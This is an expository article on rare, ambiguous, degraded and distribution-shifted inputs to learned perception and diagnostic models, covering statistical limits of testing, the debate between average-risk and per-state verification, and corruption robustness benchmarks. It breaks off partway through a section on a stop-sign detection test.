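# Rare, Ambiguous and Context-Shifted Inputs to Learned Perception and Diagnostic Models

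## The five kinds of difficult input

A learned perception model turns a sensor's signal into a description of the scene. Given an image from a car's camera, it may return a box around each pedestrian or assign every pixel to a category such as road, cyclist or sky. A learned diagnostic model takes evidence about a patient or a machine, such as a chest X-ray or the vibration record of a pump, and returns a probable disease or fault. Developers build both kinds of model from examples rather than hand-written rules. People attach the right answer, called the label, to each example, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible on average.

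Developers then need to know whether the model works on inputs outside its training examples, so they hold back part of the collection as a test set and count the model's errors on it. The test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, partly because a second collection costs as much to gather and label as the first. Splitting one collection at random also gives both parts the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every kind of input and answer, so a gap between training and test scores points to memorised examples rather than a difference in the data.

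Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief behind this practice, that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution. The random split makes this true of the training and test sets. But no score computed from the development data (everything used for training, tuning and testing before release) can establish that it also holds in deployment, when the model meets inputs that its developers did not select.

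### Definitions and examples

An ambiguous input does not contain enough information for even an ideal observer to determine the right answer. A single camera frame can show a woman standing at the kerb and looking down the road, but not whether she is about to cross or is waiting for a lift. On a chest X-ray, a white patch at the base of a lung can come from pneumonia or collapsed lung tissue, and a radiologist may need a blood test or a second scan to tell which.

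A degraded input has lost information through weather, dirt, glare, motion, a sensor fault or poor acquisition. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of low sun blinding a camera while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. The medical counterpart is an MRI scan in which blur from the patient's movement hides a small lesion.

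Signals conflict when two sources of information, each usable alone, point to different answers. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a scheme for describing unusual driving scenes, includes people pictured on a billboard. A camera-based detector may report pedestrians where a laser scanner measures a flat board. In an emergency department, a patient with chest pain may have a normal heart trace but a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

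Features can also be common individually in the development data but rarely or never occur together there. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Any respectable data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person rests a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A heart attack in a 30-year-old woman is a comparable case in medicine, since hospital records contain many heart attacks and many 30-year-old women, but few heart attacks in women of that age.

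Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the development data and that of the inputs in deployment. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout differ. Similarly, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model developed elsewhere may have different scanners and older patients. Strictly speaking, a shift is a property of a whole stream of inputs, whereas a single X-ray can be blurred or ambiguous by itself.

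### Rare in the world, or missing from the data

Most of these definitions do not depend on how often an input occurs. A rare combination, for example, is one that is rare in the data, however often it occurs on the road. Koopman illustrates the difference by drawing the development data as points on a plane, in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the clusters. A model without examples there may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet when it should do something in between. A flood lies far outside both clusters, and the data provide no basis for extrapolating to it. Koopman counts both as out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that the distribution behind the development data would not normally produce. The usual response to both is to collect more data.

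His harder case is an event that belongs to the distribution but is too rare to have appeared in the sample, such as spilled oil or sand making a dry road slippery. Koopman compares this to recording the results of a million lottery tickets, which will almost certainly include no jackpot even though jackpots are part of the game. Driving in more varied weather fills the gap between dry and wet roads but helps much less with oil or sand. This is because Koopman expects driving to have a heavy tail, in which very many individually rare events together carry a substantial share of the probability.

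Hodge and colleagues drop the picture's assumption that the model handles any new point inside a cluster correctly. They start from the operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and so on in which a maker declares a system fit to operate, and illustrate it with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain but poorly covered by the data. The model can also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the best overall score in training happened to come at the expense of accuracy on that sign.

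A common situation can be missing from the data. If developers keep their test cars away from construction zones, the data will include few people in high-visibility vests, although any city has plenty of them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it lacked training in rain and around construction. Developers can also collect many examples of a rare situation by staging it. A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer is rare on any one trip, but developers can repeat the scene as often as their budget allows. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) words its examples almost as stage directions for this purpose.

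The term "edge case" blurs this difference. Engineers traditionally used it for an extreme value or a boundary condition. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) finds no unified definition and quotes two. In the older one, by Koopman and colleagues, an edge case is a rare situation that needs specific design attention and stops being an edge case once developers have identified and handled it. Vater and colleagues added novel situations, such as the arrival of e-scooters, and restricted the term to the boundary of one parameter, using "corner case" for combinations. Koopman has since dropped rarity in the world from his definition. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) defines an edge case as something insufficiently addressed in training, whether or not people consider it rare or extreme.

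How "edge case" is defined affects who must answer for a failure. If the term means a situation that is rare in the world, a company can use that rarity as an excuse, and Koopman complains that companies do. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told developers in July 2026 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". If the term instead means a gap in the data, a company can't excuse a failure by saying that the situation is rare on the road.

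Koopman seems to go too far in arguing that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an encounter with an edge case. An ambiguous input can cause a model to err even with unlimited training data, and the traffic sign that the model failed to learn was in its training data. He could reply that training had not sufficiently addressed the sign, but then "edge case" means little more than "the model got it wrong", and testers cannot use it to look for problems in advance. The term is safe to use only if the writer specifies whether the situation is rare in the world or poorly represented in the development data.

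### Ambiguity and shift in symbols

P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer given the input x. For a clear image of a stop sign, P(y | x) is close to 1 for "stop sign" and close to 0 for every other class. An input is ambiguous when P(y | x) is spread over several classes. For example, if 60 per cent of patients with identical-looking X-rays have pneumonia and 40 per cent have collapsed lung tissue, an ideal observer who always names pneumonia is still wrong in 40 per cent of cases. The lowest possible error rate on an input is 1 − max P(y | x), where the maximum is taken over the classes. More training data cannot lower this rate, but it can be lowered with more information about the patient, such as another X-ray view or a blood test.

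The confidence a model reports with its answer is at best an estimate of P(y | x). Neural networks, the usual type of learned perception model, can give wrong answers with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the basic problems of neural networks.

The types of distribution shift follow from two ways of splitting the joint probability of inputs and answers:

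P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In a covariate shift, as Hodge and colleagues define it, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, dark images become frequent, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Causes include blurred cameras, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

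In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for a given label, stays the same. For example, a model might correctly flag 90 per cent of diseased patients and wrongly flag 10 per cent of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it, only about 8 per cent are correct, even though the images of sick and healthy people look the same as before. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift.

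Concept shift changes p(y | x) but not p(x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. If a medical body lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings that counted as normal become abnormal. More data with the old labels would only reinforce the old answer. In practice, several factors often change together. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital robot that switches from working with staff to working with patients, and they expect both its inputs and their meaning to shift.

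### Overlaps and rival classifications

Fog belongs under nearly all of these headings. Thin fog lowers the contrast of an image, but an ideal observer could still find the pedestrian, and better training can help a model that misses her. As the fog thickens, the image becomes ambiguous, and P(y | x) for the grey shape ahead spreads over "pedestrian", "post" and "nothing". A radar echo from the same spot may then conflict with the camera image. If fog is more frequent in deployment than in the development data, there is also covariate shift.

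*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of people who test such systems, includes a rare combination that one respondent gave as an example of what current tests lack: a black animal crosses the road at night, in heavy fog, while the car is moving at high speed. In the same study, 58.9 per cent of responses mentioned too little diversity in corner cases.

The remedy depends on how severe the damage is. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) distinguish noise, in which small failures degrade an image, from severe sensor failures that leave an image without semantic value, such as a black frame. No training can recover an answer from a black frame. Ambiguity also depends on how much the model receives. Bogdoll and colleagues show three successive images in which a pedestrian crosses, passes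 out of sight and reappears. Nothing in the middle image shows that she is there, so a model needs the other images to infer it.

Published classifications divide difficult inputs differently. Most come from driving, where the common term is "corner case". *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gave an early formal definition of a corner case as a non-predictable relevant object or class in a relevant location. Breitenstein and colleagues adopted this definition and sorted corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect in theory. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) instead proposed two types, semantic (a new object in a familiar-looking scene) and covariate (familiar content under an unfamiliar overall appearance).

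| Level in Breitenstein and colleagues | One of their examples | Type in Schmidt and colleagues | Closest kind of difficult input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Setting sun blinds the camera | Covariate | Degraded input |
| Domain | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain | Covariate | Distribution shift |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Semantic | Out-of-distribution input |
| Scene | A storm has felled a tree onto the street | Semantic, or none if the model ignores location | Rare combination |
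| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a trailer | Partly outside perception | Ambiguous input, until the person appears |

Schmidt and colleagues object that lists of examples are subjective. Breitenstein and colleagues, for instance, list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues observe that BMW's and Daimler's conditionally automated systems operate only in traffic jams. They instead define corner cases from the data alone, so that a new input x with label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the distribution of the collected data. Under this definition, fog is no longer a corner case once the collected data include enough of it.

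The definition has two weak points. First, every new photograph differs from every stored one, so a probability near zero has no practical meaning without a measure of similarity, and the method has to estimate density from the model's internal representations. Second, the definition leaves out ambiguous inputs that occur every day.

Papers also use the same words for different things. Schmidt and colleagues use "semantic" for cases that involve a new object. In the 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, a "semantic shift" involves only known classes, with unfamiliar attributes or surroundings, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck. Hodge and colleagues use the same phrase for changes in the labels. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues treated "corner case", "edge case", "dangerous scenario" and "traffic violation" as synonyms in the search for their review of 110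 studies, *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). The field has not settled its terms since then. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, still describes corner cases by the levels of taxonomies published between 2020 and 2022.

### Better averages, or a check of each state

The disagreement over terms reflects a practical choice about how to judge a model. Here, a state means a set of situations that share the conditions on which the right output depends, such as "pedestrian, night, rain". A developer can judge the model by its average error, which weights each state by its frequency. Difficult inputs then resemble noise, causing scattered errors whose total should fall with more data and better training.

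The alternative is verification, in which the developer states a requirement, such as that the car must detect every pedestrian within its braking distance, and checks that the model meets it throughout a stated set of conditions. A model that fails whenever it rains at night then fails verification, however good its average performance is.

Verification requires a list of states, but Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, and the rival classifications show that researchers do not even agree on the headings for such a list. No system can meet a requirement to give the right answer for an ambiguous input, so it has to be required to do something else, such as slow down or pass the case to a person. How much verification is worthwhile depends on how the errors are distributed. A better average may be enough if they are spread thinly over all states, but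 if they are concentrated in particular states and persist while the average improves, someone has to check those states one by one.

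## What an average test score can show about rare inputs

A test score adds up the errors from every state, so a state that seldom occurs has little effect on it. Harm adds up in a similar way, except that the cost of each error also counts. Let p(s) be the probability that an input belongs to state s, f(s) the model's failure rate in that state, and c(s) the average cost of a failure there. The expected harm per input is then

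R = Σ p(s) · f(s) · c(s)

where the sum runs over all states. The ordinary error rate is the same sum with every cost set to 1.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has an error rate of about 5 per cent. One input in 1,000 shows a person in dark clothes on a wet, unlit road, and the model fails on half of these. These failures add 0.05 percentage points (0.001 × 0.5) to the error rate. A test of 10,000 random inputs contains about ten such cases, and the model gets about five of them wrong. But it gets about 500 inputs wrong in total, and that number typically varies by about 22 between random test sets. Nobody could tell from the score whether the model detected all the people in dark clothes or missed half of them.

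Looking at the ten cases separately helps only a little, because five failures in ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate from about 19 to 81 per cent. If the state occurs only once in 10,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

A rare state that barely affects the average score can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose missing one of these pedestrians is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error. The state then contributes 0.5 to the expected harm per input, while all other states together contribute about 0.05, so 1 per cent of the errors causes about 90 per cent of the harm.

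*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training procedures also give each example the same weight, whereas safety engineers measure risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Developers can give dangerous examples more weight or include more of them, but only if they know which examples are dangerous.

### The rule of three

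A tester who wants to show that the model rarely fails in a particular state needs to know how many clean encounters are enough. If the true failure rate is F and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below F, n must be large enough that a model with failure rate F would get through only 5 per cent of the time:

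(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. Equivalently, if a model has no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The tester needs about 300 encounters without a failure to bound the failure rate in the dark-clothes state at 1 per cent. The state occurs once in 1,000 inputs, so this takes about 300,000 random inputs. The test set of 10,000 has only ten such cases. Even if the model got all ten right, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent by the exact formula.

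A model also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 encounters. Allowing one failure raises the number of encounters needed to about 470. The encounters must also be independent, so thirty video frames of the same pedestrian count as little more than one encounter.

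Developers can stage the scene 300 times, or search an archive for it, instead of collecting 300,000 random inputs. This only works for scenes that somebody has thought of, and the staged scenes have to vary as much as the real ones do.

### Miles, hours and years

When the permitted failure rate is very low, the rule of three requires a very large number of trials without a failure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

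That figure is a minimum, since it assumes nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human one. The fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating that improvement at 95 per cent confidence. This would take the same 100 cars roughly 500 years. Demonstrating an improvement of 5 per cent would require 215 billion miles.

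*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that mileage models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figures above are largely unaffected. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula for trials without failures, and a fleet driving 11 billion miles at the assumed rate would have about 99 deaths, well above the minimum of 30 that Kalra and Paddock set for using the normal approximation.

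A better objection is that crashes are much more common than deaths. Peter Bishop pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers in 2016 that, by RAND's own graph, about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. This matters especially for rare conditions, because a million miles in dry suburbs can establish a low crash rate there without including a single wet, unlit road. Robotaxi fleets now produce crash statistics on a useful scale, but comparing them with human drivers still requires matching the driving conditions.

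Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the same mailing list, calls it more realistic to ask how much evidence driving adds to what developers already have, since nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions. The post also accepts Koopman's point that it is normally wrong to assume that the system and its conditions stay the same. After retraining, the old model's miles are evidence about the new model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

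Software engineers had found similar limits two decades before Kalra and Paddock. Aviation authorities require critical equipment in civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

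Engineers usually find a fault, fix it and test again, and they might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs per second the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

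*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why returns diminish in this way. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In the paper's data from a command-and-control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

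These results carry over only partly to perception and diagnosis. Retraining a learned model on one kind of error can change its answers elsewhere, so its errors can't be treated as a list of separate bugs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount. Diagnostic models can, however, be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but needs only a tenth of a second to test each input, could meet their billion-to-one target with 1.32 years of testing. A model that reads stored scans is close to this case, so its developers are more likely to run out of reliably diagnosed scans of the rare condition than to run out of computing time.

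When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they similarly observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and its judgement of right and wrong answers could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what engineers can claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and every claim needs a stated level of confidence.

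### The heavy tail

These calculations treat failures as one kind of event with one rate. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why the number of kinds of failure also matters. He imagines a billion-mile test programme for a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

In his first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different, and they cover only 1 per cent of the kinds. Fixing them all raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

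The same repair effort can have completely different effects on two vehicles with the same failure rate in testing. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. He is more tentative about whether the real world has such a tail, and the slide that presents the idea has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The numbers in his example are assumptions, and real driving presumably includes both frequent and very rare surprises.

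Rarity also makes training harder. In a 2024 article on automated vehicles, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng described this as the "curse of rarity", in which safety-critical events are rare and the situations where they can occur vary in many dimensions. If one training example in a million shows such an event, only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will contain one, so nearly every adjustment to the model comes from ordinary driving. Rarity makes the failure rate hard to estimate too. With n random samples and a failure probability p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million samples.

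Recent work aims to reduce that number by testing where failures are likely. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a method that first learns roughly where safe behaviour ends and then concentrates tests there. It corrects for the oversampling with importance sampling, which weights each result by how often the situation would occur in normal operation. The method gives an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 per cent.

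The method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing in two simulated examples, a car's adaptive cruise control and a small drone holding its height. DNV states that the bound depends on the simulator resembling the real system and on the assumed frequencies being right. Those conditions are easier to meet for distance and speed in a braking manoeuvre than for everything a camera might see. The bound does not account for events the simulator cannot produce, whatever sampling method the testers use.

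### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Developers can estimate how much of the tail remains unseen without knowing what is in it. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a company has logged N events and sorted them by type, and N₁ of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about

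N₁ / N

If a log contains 10,000 events and 200 types that occurred only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 2 per cent. An event removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the remaining events only if it was the sole event of that type, which is true of 200 events in 10,000.

In Koopman's example, the estimate distinguishes the two cases, which the failure rate could not do. With 100 kinds of surprise, each seen about ten times, hardly any kind occurs exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 logged surprises are the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 99 per cent. A company that keeps such a log can therefore tell whether its repairs are catching up with the surprises.

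The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the logged ones, so it does not cover a new city or a new scanner. It also depends on how the company sorts events into types. Finer types make the unseen share larger, because "animal on road" may have occurred fifty times but "horse on road at dusk" only once. The estimate also does not measure how serious a new event would be. If the chance of a new event is 2 per cent, that event could be an unfamiliar bus advertisement or an overturned fuel tanker.

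### The argument for checking each state

One reason to verify a model is that its failures within a state are often systematic. A detector might miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of video frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in ten successive frames would be one in 10 billion, and the car could safely ignore an occasional miss. But successive frames look almost the same, so if the detector misses her because she is wearing a yellow raincoat, it will probably miss her in all ten. Averaging over frames removes independent errors but not systematic ones.

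*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calculates that a vision system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of about 99.999997 per cent to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the lowest reliability level in aviation. That requirement is too strict if single-frame errors are independent and harmless, because combining frames can correct them. Combining frames doesn't help with a systematic failure that lasts as long as a pedestrian is in view.

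Foretellix, a company that makes software for testing automated vehicles, gave an example in 2016 of how a rare driving condition can escape notice. A car may drift out of its lane once in 100 miles on average, which is tolerable, but ten times as often on hilly roads with the sun ahead. If such roads make up 1 per cent of its driving, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.09 departures per 100 miles. But some accidents happen only when two neighbouring cars drift towards each other at the same time. On the sunny, hilly roads these accidents become 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely, which nearly doubles their overall rate.

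That example depends on both cars having the same weakness, as cars running the same model normally do. Lohn notes that differences among human operators give some protection against fleet-wide failure. One radiologist may overlook a certain kind of fracture, but a colleague may well catch it. A second copy of the same diagnostic model gives the same answer to the same scan, so it is useless as a second opinion. Copies can also fail at the same time. Koopman asks, for instance, whether robotaxi companies would have enough remote staff if a power cut left many cars needing help at once.

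Harm also differs between states, as the dark-clothes example showed, and a low total does not show who bears it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that developers must avoid transferring risk even when the net risk falls. For example, a fleet could reduce total deaths by saving many passengers while killing a smaller number of additional pedestrians, who never agreed to the exchange.

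Finally, some requirements apply to each state separately. A driver who always stops for school buses in daylight must still stop for them at night. Koopman (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting all safety constraints, as demonstrated by a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). Under that definition, a very good result on one constraint cannot make up for violating another.

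### The argument for judging the total

The argument against requiring a vehicle to pass in every condition is that keeping it off the road could lead to more deaths. A technology that lowered the death rate by 20 per cent across all driving would have saved about 6,500 of the 32,719 people who died on United States roads in 2013. If it were worse than human drivers only in hail, a regulator who required a pass in every condition would still block it, and far more people would die than would have been killed by its failures in hail. Kalra and Paddock also count failing to recognise a safer vehicle as a serious error, because it delays the benefit. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, reports that some in the industry see a moral imperative to deploy for this reason, though he regards lower net harm as only a starting point.

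*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, includes the reply that a pharmaceutical company cannot avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. The post calls both the original argument and this reply compelling. The comparison works well against releasing an untested system, but less well against releasing one with a proven net benefit. Regulators approve drugs that harm some patients if they help enough others, although doctors can avoid prescribing them to the patients at risk. The equivalent for a car would be to stay parked in hail, but someone would first have to know that hail is a problem.

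Supporters of the total can also challenge the heavy-tail argument. In Koopman's example, each repair removes only one kind of surprise, but learning from examples is useful because a model can answer correctly on inputs it has never seen. If training on one kind of surprise also taught the model to handle 99 others, and the groups did not overlap, 1,000 repairs would cover all 100,000 kinds. More data would then shrink the tail quickly. Lohn's experiments give this some support, since the models he tested got worse gradually as inputs moved away from the training distribution. However, Koopman reports that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case that prompted it. Experiments, rather than the arithmetic of rare events, are needed to find out how many kinds of surprise one repair fixes.

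The most serious practical objection is that verification requires a list of states and a specification for each, and nobody has either in full. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to a driving system. Even ten conditions, such as weather, lighting and road type, with five values each produce almost 10 million combinations. Testing each combination over 300 encounters without a failure would take about 3 billion encounters. Some states would also pass by luck. If a model had a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent in each of 1,000 states, about 50 of them would still pass the 300-encounter test.

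Foretellix adds that checking a rate in each region works only for regions that engineers thought of beforehand, and that almost every rule has exceptions. For example, a car should stay off the pavement unless it must go there to avoid hitting someone. Even within a single state, testing bounds only the average failure rate, so a detector can pass 300 tests in "pedestrian, night, rain" and still miss everyone with a black umbrella. Formal proof can in principle cover every input in a defined set, but someone still has to define the set.

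### What each side has to assume

The argument from total harm requires an estimate of R, with the right frequencies and harms, and an average test score alone doesn't provide one. The example at the start of this section shows that a few rare states in which failures are very harmful can account for most of R while hardly affecting the error rate. Someone who cares only about the total therefore has a strong reason to test those states separately and in large numbers, because otherwise the largest terms in the sum are guesses. An average score is enough only if failures are about equally harmful across states, the test inputs match deployment, and no state combines a high failure rate with severe harm.

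The argument for verification holds only if failures cluster in states that people can name in advance, each state has a sensible requirement, and there are enough independent examples or a proof that replaces them. Those conditions are realistic for pedestrians at night or for a common disease in a particular age group. They are much less realistic for the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second case, where there is no list of states to verify and random testing turns up only 1 per cent of the kinds.

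Some people judge a model only by the total harm it causes, while others think each group of road users or patients is owed a minimum level of safety. Both have reason to run much the same tests for conditions that people can name, such as hail, but they disagree about what to do with a bad result. Only those who look at total harm alone can accept a failure in hail if the gains elsewhere are large enough. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about whether greater safety for some people can justify less safety for others.

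## Experiments with degraded inputs

Experiments can show whether failures cluster in particular states, and degraded inputs are the easiest kind to experiment on. The tester takes clean images with known labels, applies a known degradation such as blur at several strengths, and records how much accuracy the model loses at each strength. The scenes, labels and model stay the same, so the degradation must cause any systematic loss. The results also give a dose–response curve, as in a drug trial.

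The comparison stops being fair at the highest levels of degradation, because the input can become ambiguous. For example, blur may remove every visible difference between a husky and a wolf.

### From ImageNet-C to current models

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard version of this design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, which gave 75 damaged versions of each photograph. The corruptions in this benchmark, ImageNet-C, include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark would test models on unfamiliar damage.

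For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the error rate, both sums run over the five severities s, and AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the much stronger ResNet-50 had 77 per cent of AlexNet's corruption error. On clean images it had only 55 per cent of AlexNet's errors (23.9 against 43.5 per cent). Three years of progress on the average score had therefore helped much less with damaged images.

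Later networks handled degraded images better. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50's accuracy fell 36 points, from 80.1 per cent on clean images to 44.3 per cent in artificial snow. DINOv2, a newer network, lost 17 points, from 84.5 to 67.2 per cent. Under shot noise, the grain typical of low light, a ResNet-50 trained only on computer-generated images fell from 42.9 to 5.1 per cent, while the ResNet-50 trained on real photographs still scored 56.3 per cent. The paper attributes this difference to the noise and blur already present in some real photographs, which give a model examples of both during training.

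Current tests often use vision-language models, which read an image together with a written question. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of these models on 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, a severe change in brightness lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. A mild "glass blur", resembling a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points, and turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3. The largest drop was 34 points, for one model given severely resampled images.

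Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models cut an image into small patches. Glass blur scrambles the detail inside a patch, while a change in brightness preserves it. Whatever the cause, how bad an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the model's performance. Mild glass blur sometimes did more damage than strong glass blur, so testing only the strongest setting doesn't show that milder ones are safe.

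The losses were also very uneven. About 65 to 90 per cent of the mild corruptions, depending on the model, lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. But InternVL3.5-4B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings. An average over all settings would largely hide these larger losses.

### A stop sign in night rain

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set a pass-or-fail test for perception with degraded inputs. It checks whether a car would detect a stop sign in time to stop, which accuracy on photographs doesn't show. The team, from the US standards agency NIST, simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour and fed its camera images to five object detectors. Each detector reported a confidence between 0 and 1 that it had found a stop sign, and values below 0.20 counted as zero.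 To pass, the mean confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and remain at least that high afterward. If two detectors scored zero within that distance, the test was failed, because the mean could be no higher than 0.60.

The stopping distance in metres, for a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, is

d = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

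With a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) is about 25.8 metres, and the simulations used 25.55. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25), it roughly doubles to 50.7 metres. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance even in rain, so their test was too lenient in wet conditions.

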